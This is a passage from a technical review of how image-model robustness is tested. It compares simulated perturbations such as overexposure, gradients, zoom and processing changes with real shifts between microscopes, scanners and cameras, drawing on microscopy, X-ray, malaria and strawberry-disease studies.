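The remedy builds on adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), a method for adjusting a trained network to new images without knowing the correct answers for them. The original network processes the old images and a copy of it processes the new ones, while a third network, the discriminator, is trained to tell the two sets of outputs apart. Training also adjusts the copy until the discriminator can no longer do so. This assumes that predictions from the new images should resemble those from the old ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption depends on having similar specimens, so the method suits a change of lamp better than a change of cell type.

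Ordinary ADDA adjusts all 16 layers of the copy. The group's version, SIT-ADDA, adjusts only the first few and freezes the rest. Adjusting one layer worked best under most of the perturbations. Overexposure by 1.7 and the strongest gradient required two. (The journal version, from April 2026, still calls that gradient 120% in one place and gives its strength as 120 in another.)

| Perturbation | Change in the images | SIT-ADDA against ADDA, in correlation | SIT-ADDA against the unadapted network |
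|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure, factor 1.7 | large | 7.8% higher | significant gain |
| Gradient, 120 grey levels | smallest | 13.2% higher | significant gain |
| Zoom, factor 1.6 | large | 14.3% higher | minimal gain |

The percentages compare two remedies and do not measure how much performance dropped. Yang and colleagues plot the unadapted network's correlation at each strength but do not state the values in the text. The text does show that overexposure and the gradient did damage that retraining could partly undo.

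The 14.3% gain for zoom is relative to ordinary ADDA, not to the unadapted network. In the journal version, Yang and colleagues add that ADDA's predictions on zoomed images were worse than the unadapted network's. If ADDA scored 0.70, for instance, SIT-ADDA would score 0.80, and the unadapted network would score above 0.70 and probably close to 0.80. Most of the apparent gain would then come from ADDA making predictions worse.

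A minimal gain from retraining also does not show how much zoom hurt the network. Suppose the correlation is 0.80 on clean images. It might fall to 0.78 on zoomed images and return to 0.79 after retraining, or fall to 0.55 and return only to 0.56. Both gains are minimal, but only the first network tolerates zoom. The paper is inconsistent about how well its network does. The results section describes the network as strongly robust to magnification, while the discussion calls the robustness partial, describes scale shifts as still challenging and says that retraining the early layers does not reliably close the gap. Partial tolerance is the safer reading, since there would be no gap to close if zoom had not reduced the network's performance.

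The model may tolerate some magnification error. Imboden and colleagues describe cells of this type as ranging from small and star-shaped to large and flattened, so a moderately enlarged small cell may still resemble some cells in the training images.

Even on this cautious reading, the size of the change in the images was a poor guide to the error. Zoom changed the images far more than the gradient did, yet the network partly tolerated zoom, while the gradient caused errors that needed correcting. Measures such as entropy and cosine similarity count changes that make no difference to a particular network's output, and they miss the importance of small changes that disturb the features the network depends on. Three perturbations of one network cannot show how often image change and prediction error rank perturbations differently, but they are enough to show that testers need to score the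 predictions.

### Where each shift acts

The arithmetic of the first layer helps explain why retraining that layer worked for two of the perturbations. If overexposure multiplies every pixel by 1.5 and nothing clips, dividing the layer's weights by 1.5 and adjusting its constants gives the deeper layers the same values as before.

The strongest gradient adds 120 grey levels over 1,024 pixels, or about 0.12 per pixel. Across a filter 4 pixels wide, that is less than half a grey level, so a filter that responds only to differences between neighbouring pixels is almost unaffected by the gradient. Real uneven lighting mostly multiplies the signal, which also enlarges those differences on the bright side, so the filter would not cancel it as well. The success against the simulated gradient may therefore overstate how well the same retraining would handle real uneven lighting.

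Zoom changes the size of every structure, from the grain inside a cell to the whole cell. A first layer with filters 4 pixels wide cannot shrink a cell from 28 pixels back to 20. This is consistent with the small gain from retraining that layer.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found a similar pattern in classification when they retrained models on a few labelled images from the new conditions. For corrupted photographs, retraining the first block of layers worked best. When the classes stayed the same but contained different kinds of object, retraining a middle block was better. On tissue images from different hospitals, which Lee and colleagues describe as differing in lighting, retraining only the first layer raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.6%, while retraining every layer raised it to 92.3%. On satellite images from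 different regions and dates, retraining the first layer raised accuracy only from 35.5% to 36.0%, while retraining the last three layers raised it to 44.9%.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports newer results for CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. Methods that adjust only CLIP's normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, were much more competitive under image corruption than under other kinds of shift.

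Which layer is best to retrain is still only indirect evidence of where a shift acts. Retraining one layer changes far fewer weights than retraining 16, which reduces the risk of overfitting a small set of images. Lee and colleagues found that the first block's advantage shrank as they added images. Yang and colleagues also had limited data, but they tried retraining only deep layers and only single layers, and the early layers still did best. They propose directly measuring how much each layer's values change between old and new images, which would be a stronger test.

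In practice, a laboratory has no correct answers to help it choose the number of layers. The group therefore measured how much its five networks for each setting differed in their predictions at each pixel. The correlation with the real stain was usually higher where the five agreed more closely, both on the perturbed images and on the real change of optics described next. Disagreement can be a sign of failure when no stain is available, but five networks trained on the same images may also make the same error.

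### From phase contrast to brightfield

Switching from phase-contrast to brightfield images cut the correlation for nuclei from about 0.98 to about 0.16, and the predictions contained stripes and long structures that did not exist. Ordinary ADDA, which adjusts all the layers, brought the correlation back to 0.91, so the brightfield images still held most of the information needed.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.91, but they would be much better suited to counting cells than to measuring their nuclei. When the group ran segmentation software on them, the positions of the nuclei matched the real ones almost perfectly, but the correlation between predicted and real areas was only about 0.67, even with outliers removed. *MMV_Im2Im*, which describes a software toolbox for image-to-image models, makes the general point that the right way to score a predicted stain depends on what a biologist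 wants to measure with it.

After the same change of optics, the CD29 network trained on phase contrast scored 0.73 on brightfield images without adaptation, against 0.16 for the supposedly easier nuclei. The shape of the target probably explains the difference. CD29 spreads over much of the cell, so a prediction that is merely brighter where there are cells already correlates well with it. Nuclei are small separate spots, so a prediction that misses them or puts them in the background loses nearly all correlation. Yang and colleagues do not give the CD29 network's phase-contrast score in the text, so its drop is unknown, but the two brightfield scores clearly depend on more than the severity of the optical change.

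ADDA raised the CD29 score only to 0.77, and its predictions had cross-shaped artefacts and lacked the signal around the nucleus. Adjusting just the first three layers gave 0.85 and restored much of that signal. In a related comparison of the two methods, PSNR rose from 19.0 to 20.8 and SSIM from 0.48 to 0.61. The PSNR increase corresponds to a fall in typical error from about 11% to 9% of the brightness range.

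For the journal version, Yang and colleagues also tried contrastive unpaired translation, which learns to turn one style of image into another without matched pairs. Its output generally looked like a fluorescence image, but its pixel values were further from those of the real stain than ADDA's were. They also added a caution that their predictions are proxies for tasks such as segmentation, not quantitative measurements of molecules. In 2021, Imboden and colleagues had presented such predictions as quantitative measurements of protein levels.

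### Four other microscopes

The last experiment used a ready-made slide of mouse kidney, with one dye for nuclei and another for actin, a protein that forms filaments in cells. The group trained networks on images from an Echo microscope, a high-end instrument, and applied them to unstained-style images from four others:

- an Etaluma laboratory microscope
- an Olympus teaching microscope with an iPhone 4 at the eyepiece
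- a 3D-printed OpenFlexure microscope with a ring of lights that imitates phase contrast
- an OpenFlexure in its standard form

The specimen came from the same kind of slide throughout, so the shift was mainly in imaging conditions. Contrast, lighting and lens defects, among other conditions, changed at once, and one of the 3D-printed set-ups used a 40× objective, whereas the laboratory microscopes used 20×. Without adaptation, the predictions showed no meaningful nuclei or actin structure. With SIT-ADDA, they showed plausible versions of both, though on the standard OpenFlexure mostly the nuclei improved.

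The group had no fluorescence images of the same fields to score these predictions against. Three of the four microscopes could not record fluorescence. The Etaluma could, and the methods mention fluorescence images from it, but the group treated matched images as unavailable for all four and used the predictions from Echo images as the reference. Two of the scores, a cosine similarity and an image-quality score that the group had fitted to the Echo predictions, measure resemblance to that reference. A network could improve on both by producing images in the style of the Echo predictions, even if the nuclei were in the wrong places.

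Human judgement gives more independent evidence. Nine experienced microscopists rated 50 images from 1 to 5 without knowing which microscope or method had produced them. For three of the microscopes, they rated the adapted predictions about as highly as the Echo predictions. On the standard OpenFlexure, the nuclei became clearer but the lumens, the open channels inside the kidney's tubes, did not. The group also checked the positions of nuclei against hand annotations in ten fields per microscope, and accuracy was near 90% on every microscope. This is good evidence that the predictions can be used to count nuclei. For actin, the experts' ratings can show that a structure looks right, but not that the dye would have appeared there.

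Yang and colleagues did not test whether the drops on perturbed images predicted the drops on real ones, and this cannot be determined from their data. The perturbation tests used stem cells and CD29, whereas the tests on four microscopes used kidney tissue, nuclei and actin. They also gave no correlation scores against a real stain for the four microscopes, so a drop cannot be calculated. CD29 was also used in a test on real images, but that test involved a switch from phase contrast to brightfield, which none of the three perturbations simulates. A direct test would be to photograph the same CD29 cells again with a longer exposure, a misaligned lamp and a different objective, then score one unchanged network on those pictures and on their simulated counterparts.

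## What a perturbation test shows: four views

Suppose a laboratory multiplies the pixel values of its test images by 1.5, and the accuracy of its cell classifier falls from 92% to 82%. Researchers could disagree about what this drop means. Some would say it measures the classifier's sensitivity to this edit, which is worth knowing in itself. Others would expect the classifier to do worse on real overexposed images than one that lost only two points. A third group would conclude little until the classifier had been tested on unaltered images from other microscopes. A fourth would first ask whether any microscope could have produced the brightened images.

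### A measurement of sensitivity

The argument for treating perturbation tests as measurements starts from the fact that models with equal test scores can behave very differently on other images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on ordinary test images. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed then determine which model the developer gets.

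Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, each infected person passes the disease to β others per day at first and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so the early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, and also with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and less than 5% in the second. An image network has millions of adjustable values instead of two, so its training images can leave much more undetermined.

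D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on 300 million other images. They tested every copy on the strongest setting of several ImageNet-C corruptions and on ObjectNet, a set of unaltered photographs of everyday objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

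| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. One developer might get a network that scores 17% on pixelated images and another a network that scores 22%. They could not predict this from the networks' ordinary scores, which had no clear correlation with the scores on corrupted images within each group. For brightness, the spread was only 0.3 points, so the argument from hidden differences is weaker for overexposure than for lost detail or contrast.

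A copy's performance on one corruption was also a poor predictor of its performance on another. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that testers should design stress tests around the needs of an application instead of relying on a standard benchmark. They borrow the term "contract" for an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test can disprove. For a program that counts nuclei, a contract might be that brightening an image by 20%, without clipping, changes the count by less than 2%. A perturbation test can disprove that statement whether or not the result predicts how the program will perform in other laboratories.

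The seed also mattered with a real change of equipment. The group trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference (*p* = 0.007).

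In 2023, Islam and colleagues applied the same reasoning to disease detection. They trained four networks on 76,205 chest X-rays. Two were convolutional and two were transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. On ordinary test images, the convolutional DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT were about equally good at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), each with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 in every patient group. Perturbing the images revealed a difference between them, as ViT's rates of correct and false alarms changed much less than DenseNet's.

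To look for a cause, the group then retrained both networks from random values instead of values learned on ImageNet photographs, and left everything else the same. ViT became much less robust, so its robustness had come at least partly from the earlier training and not from the transformer design alone. Islam and colleagues recommended making stress testing a standard part of the clinical validation of such models. Their comparison of architectures is now mainly of historical interest, but the method of changing one thing and measuring again applies to any model.

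The malaria study that Al Kafi and colleagues published in August 2026 shows how specific such a diagnosis can be. Their program uses simple rules instead of a neural network to describe each blood cell. It treats every pixel brighter than 10 (out of 255) as part of the cell and looks there for spots that are darker than their surroundings. It then passes five measurements, including the number, size and colour saturation of the spots, to a classifier. The group applied seven perturbations at two strengths each. These are some of the results:

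| Images | Accuracy | Infected cells recognised | Uninfected cells recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.3% | 91.7% | 97.0% |
| Brightness × 0.7 | 94.2% | 90.7% | 97.8% |
| Brightness × 1.3 | 92.4% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Contrast × 0.7 | 51.5% | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Strong blur | 55.0% | 95.2% | 12.7% |
| Shrunk to 32 pixels and enlarged | 58.6% | 97.0% | 18.1% |

In the last three rows, the program calls nearly every cell infected. Al Kafi and colleagues say these changes destroy the local contrast that spot detection depends on, which produces false spots all over the cell. But lower contrast should leave fewer pixels clearly darker than their surroundings.

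Another possible cause is the program's cut-off for separating each cell from its black background, which treats pixel values above 10 as part of the cell. Reducing contrast normally moves all pixel values towards a middle value. With a middle value of 128 and a factor of 0.7, black becomes 0.3 × 128, or about 38, so the program would treat the background as part of the cell. Along the cell's edge, the background is much darker than its surroundings and would count as a spot. Blurring and shrinking also spread light from the cell into the background. If this explanation is right, the weakness would be easy to fix.

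The same study shows that more severe perturbations do not always reduce accuracy more. Strong JPEG compression lowered accuracy to 89.9%, but milder compression lowered it to 85.7%. Islam and colleagues had found steady changes with severity, so they showed only one strength in each direction.

Al Kafi and colleagues write that the perturbations add information about robustness but cannot replace images from other microscopes, cameras, staining batches or laboratories. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for networks that turn medical images into numerical summaries, describes a similar limit. Its five perturbations represent worse image quality, "not changes in anatomy, pathology, or population", and it tests a change of hospital separately. It also uses the image's identifier to set the random part of each perturbation, so every network receives the same altered image.

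The measurement is hard to fault when the claims are this modest, but someone still has to choose which perturbations to test, and that choice depends on some belief about real images. A model may be very sensitive to a change that never occurs in use. D'Amour and colleagues call it a major challenge to design tests that match an application and cover its likely failures.

### A stand-in for images that are hard to collect

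Most laboratories run these tests to learn how a model will perform on real images. Testing a model on real overexposure requires taking overexposed pictures and having experts label them, then repeating the work for each lamp fault and each objective. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) argue for using simulated corruptions instead. They study networks that label every pixel of a street scene, for which real tests require driving in snow, in fog and at night.

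They argue that if the networks that do well on artificially corrupted images also do well in real bad weather, corrupted images could be a cheap alternative to real tests. If not, developers still need extensive real tests at every stage of development. The correlation they found was strong overall but weak for brightness and fog, and they concluded that developers do not need to go out and photograph shifted conditions.

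This argument has the advantage that the altered images need not look real. Two tests whose images look different to a person can still rank networks in the same order if both expose the same weakness, such as a reliance on fine texture, which snow and noise both obscure.

But a test that ranks models correctly can still mispredict how much performance they will lose. Suppose three networks lose 2, 4 and 6 points on altered images and 10, 20 and 30 points on real ones. The two sets of losses correlate perfectly, so a developer who uses the test to choose a network will pick the best one. A laboratory that already owns that network and relies on the test will expect to lose 2 points but lose 10. Agnihotri and colleagues limit their conclusion to relative comparisons, which are more useful for choosing among many models than for deciding whether to trust one.

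*Failure or Drift?* (2026) applies a similar standard to programs that work out a camera's path from video while building a map of its surroundings. It interprets the street-scene results as strong agreement on average, but with mismatches for particular corruptions. The study checks whether the programs fail in similar ways and rank in the same order under artificial and real corruptions. It does not expect equal errors, because a small early error in mapping can alter everything that follows.

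### Testing on unaltered images

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, object that nobody specifies real changes in advance. Photographs from a new source may differ in composition, types of object, lighting and many other ways, and no rule describes the whole difference. A tester can simulate only changes that someone has thought of and can write down.

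Testing every defect separately can still miss failures, because defects can combine. Suppose two pixels have values of 160 and 170. Overexposure by a factor of 1.5 changes them to 240 and 255, and a gradient that adds 80 grey levels to both changes them to 240 and 250. The pixels remain distinct in either case. If the gradient follows the overexposure, however, the values would be 320 and 335, and the file stores both as 255. A model could therefore pass both separate tests and fail when the defects occur together. A tester can combine perturbations, but ten defects, each either absent or present at one of three strengths, give 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million. A photograph from a badly adjusted microscope contains a combination that occurs in practice.

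Taori and colleagues also want to separate robustness from general accuracy. They compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted images, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. Effective robustness takes this into account:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(clean accuracy)

Here β is the typical accuracy under shift of ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. If ordinary models that score 80% on clean images usually reach 70% under the shift, and those that score 90% usually reach 80%, the first model has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4. The group compared 204 models this way and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to unaltered images.

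Taori and colleagues call artificial shifts a good starting point because the changes are exactly defined and easy to apply. They leave open the possibility that a particular artificial change predicts a particular real one, and they ask for tests on real changes in addition to artificial ones. They also warn against using their results as a reason to stop research on corruptions.

They also concede that their real test sets cover only a small number of the shifts that could occur, which weakens the strict view considerably. A laboratory that tests its model on unaltered images from a colleague's microscope gets real evidence of how the model performs on that microscope, but the next instrument it buys may differ in other ways.

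Results on real images are also harder to interpret. If a score falls by 12 points on another hospital's slides, the cause could be the lamp, the stain, the patients or the labels. Taori and colleagues therefore concentrate on test sets whose labels people have checked thoroughly, so that an ideal classifier would lose almost no accuracy. Without such a check, a model can appear fragile only because the new images are harder. Kalinin and colleagues guarded against this in their virtual staining study by showing that a network trained on the stem cell images could predict them well.

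### Better simulations

Another view is that laboratories need simulations, but that editing finished images is too crude. Oala and colleagues instead simulate part of the imaging chain, starting from raw sensor data. They aim to combine the realism of pictures from other cameras with the freedom to create new cases.

Their criterion for a physically faithful image can be written as a formula. Let Φ′ be the processing in the other camera. A test image *v* is physically faithful for that camera if

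*v* = Φ′(*x*) for some raw sensor reading *x*

If a camera smooths away noise as its last step, its pictures cannot contain strong noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel. Adding such noise to a finished picture creates an image the camera could not produce, so a model's failure on that image may not be evidence of how it would perform on the camera's actual pictures.

Oala and colleagues also argue that a simulated chain makes the test clearer, because every setting has a name and a value. Testers can therefore state what changed and judge whether the change is plausible. The processing steps are also differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change in each setting affects the model's error. An engineer can then look for the settings that do the most harm and specify the range in which the model is safe to use.

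The malaria study shows why this could matter. In an ordinary brightfield picture, the glass around a blood cell is bright, so the black background must come from software that cut the cells out. If a real microscope had poor contrast, the cells would look duller, but the same software would presumably still make the background black. The grey background that seems to have misled the classifier would never appear. The fall to 51.5% correctly measures the classifier's sensitivity to the edit, but it could be a badly wrong forecast for a microscope with poor contrast.

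But Oala and colleagues' software only partly addresses the defects discussed here. It simulates the processing after the sensor, whereas uneven illumination and a wrong objective affect the light before it reaches the sensor. Exposure is easier to include because their published data contain 8,928 raw images of varied intensity.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, learn the shift from images instead of modelling the apparatus. They still recommend stress testing, but argue that simple changes, such as those to brightness and contrast, fail to capture realistic clinical variation and can make a model look more robust than it is. One of them, Ben Glocker, also co-wrote the 2023 study that recommended stress tests with brightness and contrast changes.

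The group trains a generative network on X-rays labelled with the scanner used and the patient's sex. To show how an X-ray might have looked on another scanner, the network infers hidden values that describe the image, then rebuilds it from those values with a different scanner label. Reusing these values should keep the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. The resulting counterfactual image keeps the original diagnosis as its label. In the group's experiments, scores on these images followed the real changes in performance more closely overall than scores on simple edits did.

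The method needs images from the target scanner, but these do not need diagnoses. This helps a hospital with many unlabelled images from a new scanner, but the network cannot imitate a scanner absent from its training images. The method also depends on an assumed causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which. For chest X-rays, the graph assumes that scanner and sex both affect the image but do not affect each other. If one scanner were in a clinic that mostly treated women, the network might mix the effects of scanner and sex.

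Oala and colleagues note that generative networks can invent artefacts, some of them hard for people to see, and give this as a reason why testers have made limited use of them. Stammel and colleagues leave an evaluation by radiologists to future work. A generative network can imitate differences that nobody knows how to describe, but for the same reason it is harder to check than a simulated chain, which has a narrower scope but lets someone inspect each step.

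### Where the views part

A laboratory can use several of these views at once. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) uses a model's responses to corrupted copies of images to decide which images to physically capture again, since editing is cheaper than photography. The views conflict when a laboratory has only the edited images and must decide what to conclude from them. Experiments can address the four questions behind this conflict.

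For Oala and colleagues, it matters a great deal whether a simulated defect affects a model as the real one does. Agnihotri and colleagues could accept some differences between the two effects as long as the ranking of models stayed the same. Someone who only wants to measure sensitivity could accept them too, but would have to describe the result precisely, for example as the effect of multiplying pixel values by 1.5 rather than the effect of overexposure.

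Using perturbed images as a substitute for real ones also requires that scores transfer from one to the other. Taori and colleagues and Agnihotri and colleagues reached seemingly conflicting findings on this because they measured different things. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores. Networks that are better at the task will tend to do better on both kinds of image, so these scores will correlate even if none of the networks is unusually robust. Taori and colleagues first subtracted the score that ordinary accuracy would predict. Both results could therefore be right, and which one matters depends on whether the laboratory wants to find the best available model or to learn whether a training method has made a model more robust.

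Changes in the sample are a separate problem, because changing the exposure does not change what kind of cell is in the image. *CRS-Bench* makes the same point about its own perturbations. But images from another hospital usually differ in both equipment and patients. If a perturbation test predicts a loss of 3 points and the real loss is 12, the simulation may have been poor, or it may have been accurate about the scanner while the other 9 points came from differences between the patients. Stammel and colleagues try to simulate part of the sample shift by changing the patient's recorded sex. They caution that the altered images may also reflect differences in how clinics photographed men and women.

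Finally, a model may do well because its training included similar changes. Developers often brighten and darken training images at random to make a model less sensitive to lighting. When Islam and colleagues added changes of brightness, contrast and brightness curve to the training, DenseNet became steadier under those same changes, but on some sources of skin photographs the added training made models less steady. An improvement of this kind shows that a model is less sensitive to brightness, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model will perform on a new scanner. Stammel and colleagues give this overlap as a reason why simple edits can overestimate robustness. The overlap did not fully explain the results of the 2023 study, since ViT also stayed steadier under changes that were not part of its training. Still, a laboratory that sees no drop at a brightness factor of 1.5 needs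 to find out whether the developer trained the model on images brightened by that much.

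## Does a simulated defect affect a model as the real one does?

*Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making* (Wang and Choi, 2026) compares simulated and real overexposure on the same task. For each of three strawberry diseases, Wang and Choi trained networks to tell diseased leaves from healthy ones, using 2,000 photographs from Korean greenhouses. They then took networks trained on ordinary photographs and tested them on artificially overexposed copies and on unaltered photographs taken in strong sun. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of diseased and healthy images that a network gets right, so guessing scores 0.5.

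| Disease | Ordinary images | Simulated overexposure | Real overexposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipburn | 0.917 | 0.607 | 0.967 |
| Phytophthora blight | 0.972 | 0.472 | 0.952 |
| Fusarium wilt | 0.982 | 0.513 | 0.977 |

Bright sun made almost no difference to the networks' performance on the real frames, but from the simulated results alone, the networks would seem nearly useless in bright sun. Their confidence also differed from their actual accuracy by 27 to 45 points on average on the simulated images, compared with 3 to 7 points on the real ones. Wang and Choi conclude that their simulation is not a proxy for the field condition it imitates. That is true of their simulation method, but the two sets of images differ in several ways besides being simulated or real.

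### How the two sets of strawberry images differ

The simulation raises brightness by 0.30 and contrast by 0.10, clips the result at 255, and then turns every pixel of 235 or more fully white. This increased the share of saturated pixels from 0.6–1.8%, depending on the disease, to 17–26%.

Wang and Choi searched their own photographs for real overexposure. They used the hour recorded in the file names to select pictures taken from 11:00 to 14:00, and kept those that were also in the top tenth for saturated pixels. This gave them 70 images for tipburn, 62 for Phytophthora blight and 72 for Fusarium wilt, with equal numbers of healthy and diseased leaves.

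These sets are small, but chance cannot explain the 48-point gap between the real and simulated scores for that disease. A score of 0.952 on 62 images means about three errors. The images show only 27 plants, but even if each plant counts as a single observation, the uncertainty is roughly 8 points either way.

A more serious problem is that the experiment seems to have compared a severe simulation with a milder real defect. The main text doesn't give the saturation of the real frames, which came from the most saturated tenth of the images. But saturated pixels cover at most 1.8% of an image on average, so in that tenth they can cover at most 18% on average, and only if all the other images have none. Most of the real frames were therefore probably much less saturated than the simulated images.

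The simulation also seems to change dark areas in a way that sunlight does not. Wang and Choi give no formula for the brightness step, but the average pixel value rose from 106–123 to 183–200. That is an increase of about 77 grey levels, which equals 0.30 of the full range. This suggests that the software adds a constant to every pixel, which turns black shadows grey. Extra light raises a sensor's readings roughly in proportion, so a shadow at 5 might rise to 10 while a leaf at 100 rises to 200. A network trained only on pictures with dark pixels could fail on the simulated images simply because they have none. Yang and colleagues' method avoids this problem by multiplying the pixel values.

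### The greenhouse gave away the answer

Wang and Choi examined their simulation because, in an earlier version of the study, some networks oddly scored higher when trained and tested on overexposed images than on the originals. One network's balanced accuracy for tipburn rose from 0.793 to 0.887. They had interpreted the higher scores as robustness to strong light.

The file names suggested another explanation. No greenhouse had supplied both healthy and diseased plants, so a network could get the right answer by recognising the greenhouse. Greenhouses differ in brightness, and clipping at a fixed value can enlarge the difference. For example, if the background value is 160 in one greenhouse and 150 in another, adding 77 gives 237 and 227. The recipe then changes 237 to 255 and leaves 227 unchanged, so a difference of 10 grey levels becomes 28.

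In the original tipburn images, saturated pixels covered 1.7% of the diseased images and 1.6% of the healthy ones. After the simulation, they covered 34.7% and 21.8%, so a network trained on the altered images could learn to recognise tipburn from the amount of white.

To measure how well such cues alone could predict disease, Wang and Choi gave a simple classifier only eight numbers describing each image's overall exposure. These numbers do not capture details such as a damaged leaf edge, yet the classifier scored 0.86, 0.92 and 0.90 for the three diseases on the original images. It scored slightly lower on the overexposed ones (0.81, 0.89 and 0.89). Exposure differences between the greenhouses therefore already predicted disease in the original images, and the simulation did not make these cues more useful overall.

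That weakens Wang and Choi's argument that unequal clipping is enough to explain the earlier rise in scores. The rise also mostly disappeared in a better experiment. The earlier experiment used a single random seed and put photographs of the same plants in both the training and test sets. With five seeds and no plant in both sets, the same network design averaged 0.895 on original tipburn images and 0.856 on overexposed ones. For the other two diseases, the averages differed by less than half a point.

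Unequal clipping may help explain the failures in the table, though. In the original photographs for Phytophthora blight, 4.6% of pixels were saturated in diseased images and 1.7% in healthy ones. The simulation reversed the order, to 15.5% in diseased images and 21.9% in healthy ones. A network that had learned to associate white areas with disease would tend to mistake healthy simulated images for diseased ones and diseased for healthy, and this is the disease whose score fell below 0.5. The order also reversed for Fusarium wilt.

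The shared greenhouses also make the good scores on real frames less convincing. Even after Wang and Choi used different plants for training and testing, nearly all the greenhouses in the test images also appeared in training. A network trained and tested on images too blurred for a person to see the leaf damage still scored 0.939 for Phytophthora blight and 0.975 for Fusarium wilt. When they separated the greenhouses too, one network's score on ordinary Phytophthora images fell from 0.989 to 0.821. They don't report testing the over-lit frames with separate greenhouses, so the networks might do much worse in bright sun in a new greenhouse.

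The study is strong evidence that one method of simulating overexposure, at one severity, gave a badly wrong prediction for these photographs. It is much weaker evidence on whether clipping by software affects a network differently from the same amount of clipping in a camera. The same collection could be used for a closer test, because fixed cameras photographed the plants every hour. A researcher could overexpose a morning picture in software until it had as many white pixels as the noon picture of the same plant, then check whether the network made the same errors on both.

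### Starting from raw sensor data

Oala and colleagues avoid some of these problems by starting from raw sensor readings, which keeps every test image physically faithful. They produce twelve versions of each picture by combining three methods of filling in the colours, two of sharpening and two of removing noise.

They trained a separate network on each version and tested every network on all twelve versions. They also tested the networks on ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity, leaving out corruptions such as fog and snow that have no counterpart in image processing. The blood-cell scores below are accuracies, and the drone scores measure the overlap between predicted and true car outlines.

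| Images | Same processing as in training | All twelve versions | ImageNet-C corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 940 white blood cells | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 548 drone photographs | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

For blood cells, the corruptions lowered the score by 27 points and the changes of processing lowered it by 2, a ratio of more than thirteen. For drone photographs, the losses were 22 and 6 points. Oala and colleagues report that ratio as more than four, although it is 3.7 when calculated from the rounded scores. Some individual losses were larger than these averages. One of the twelve versions sharply reduced the accuracy of several blood-cell networks trained on other versions.

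These ratios compare different kinds of change. Replacing one noise filter with another is a smaller disturbance than adding noise, and none of the twelve versions altered the brightness curve or the amount of light. The ratios also depend on the chosen severity, since weaker corruptions would do less damage. Oala and colleagues acknowledge that a direct comparison is impossible. Their results show that standard corruptions badly overestimate the effect of changing these three processing steps, but not that a simulated loss of light exaggerates the effect of a real one.

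Oala and colleagues also compared how the networks ranked in the two kinds of test. For blood cells, none of the top three networks across the twelve versions was in the top three under the corruptions, and for drone photographs only one was. The correlation between the full rankings was about 0.12 for blood cells and 0.24 for drone photographs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The group sees this as a risk for anyone who uses unfaithful tests to choose a model.

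The evidence for that risk is weaker than it looks, because the networks were so similar. All twelve blood-cell networks averaged between 0.79 and 0.83 across the twelve versions, so chance could easily have changed their order. They shared a design and differed only in how their training images had been processed. A test that cannot tell such similar networks apart might still distinguish a good model from a poor one.

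A physically faithful change can also greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In another experiment, Oala and colleagues used software to search for the processing settings that harmed a network most while changing the picture as little as possible. For blood cells, the most harmful settings were noise removal and the black level, a constant that the camera subtracts from every raw reading. At one point in the search, changes to the blur setting altered the picture almost twice as much as changes to the black level but reduced accuracy about a third less. If the strawberry simulation does add a constant to every pixel, it may resemble a wrong black level more than overexposure.

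Starting from raw data would also change what an overexposed area looks like. The sensor saturates before the software corrects the tint of the lighting by multiplying red, green and blue by separate factors. If these factors are 1, 0.7 and 0.9, an area where all three colours have reached the sensor's maximum ends up at 100%, 70% and 90% of full brightness, and looks pink unless a later step corrects it. Brightening the finished picture turns the same area white. A model that uses colour might react differently to pink and white areas, but monochrome microscope cameras avoid this problem.

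Oala and colleagues did not run that test, because their experiments vary only the processing. Their published data include extra intensity levels, which they computed with a calibrated model of the sensor. These levels only make the image darker, so they can be used to test models on dim images but not on overexposed ones.

### Changing the real exposure

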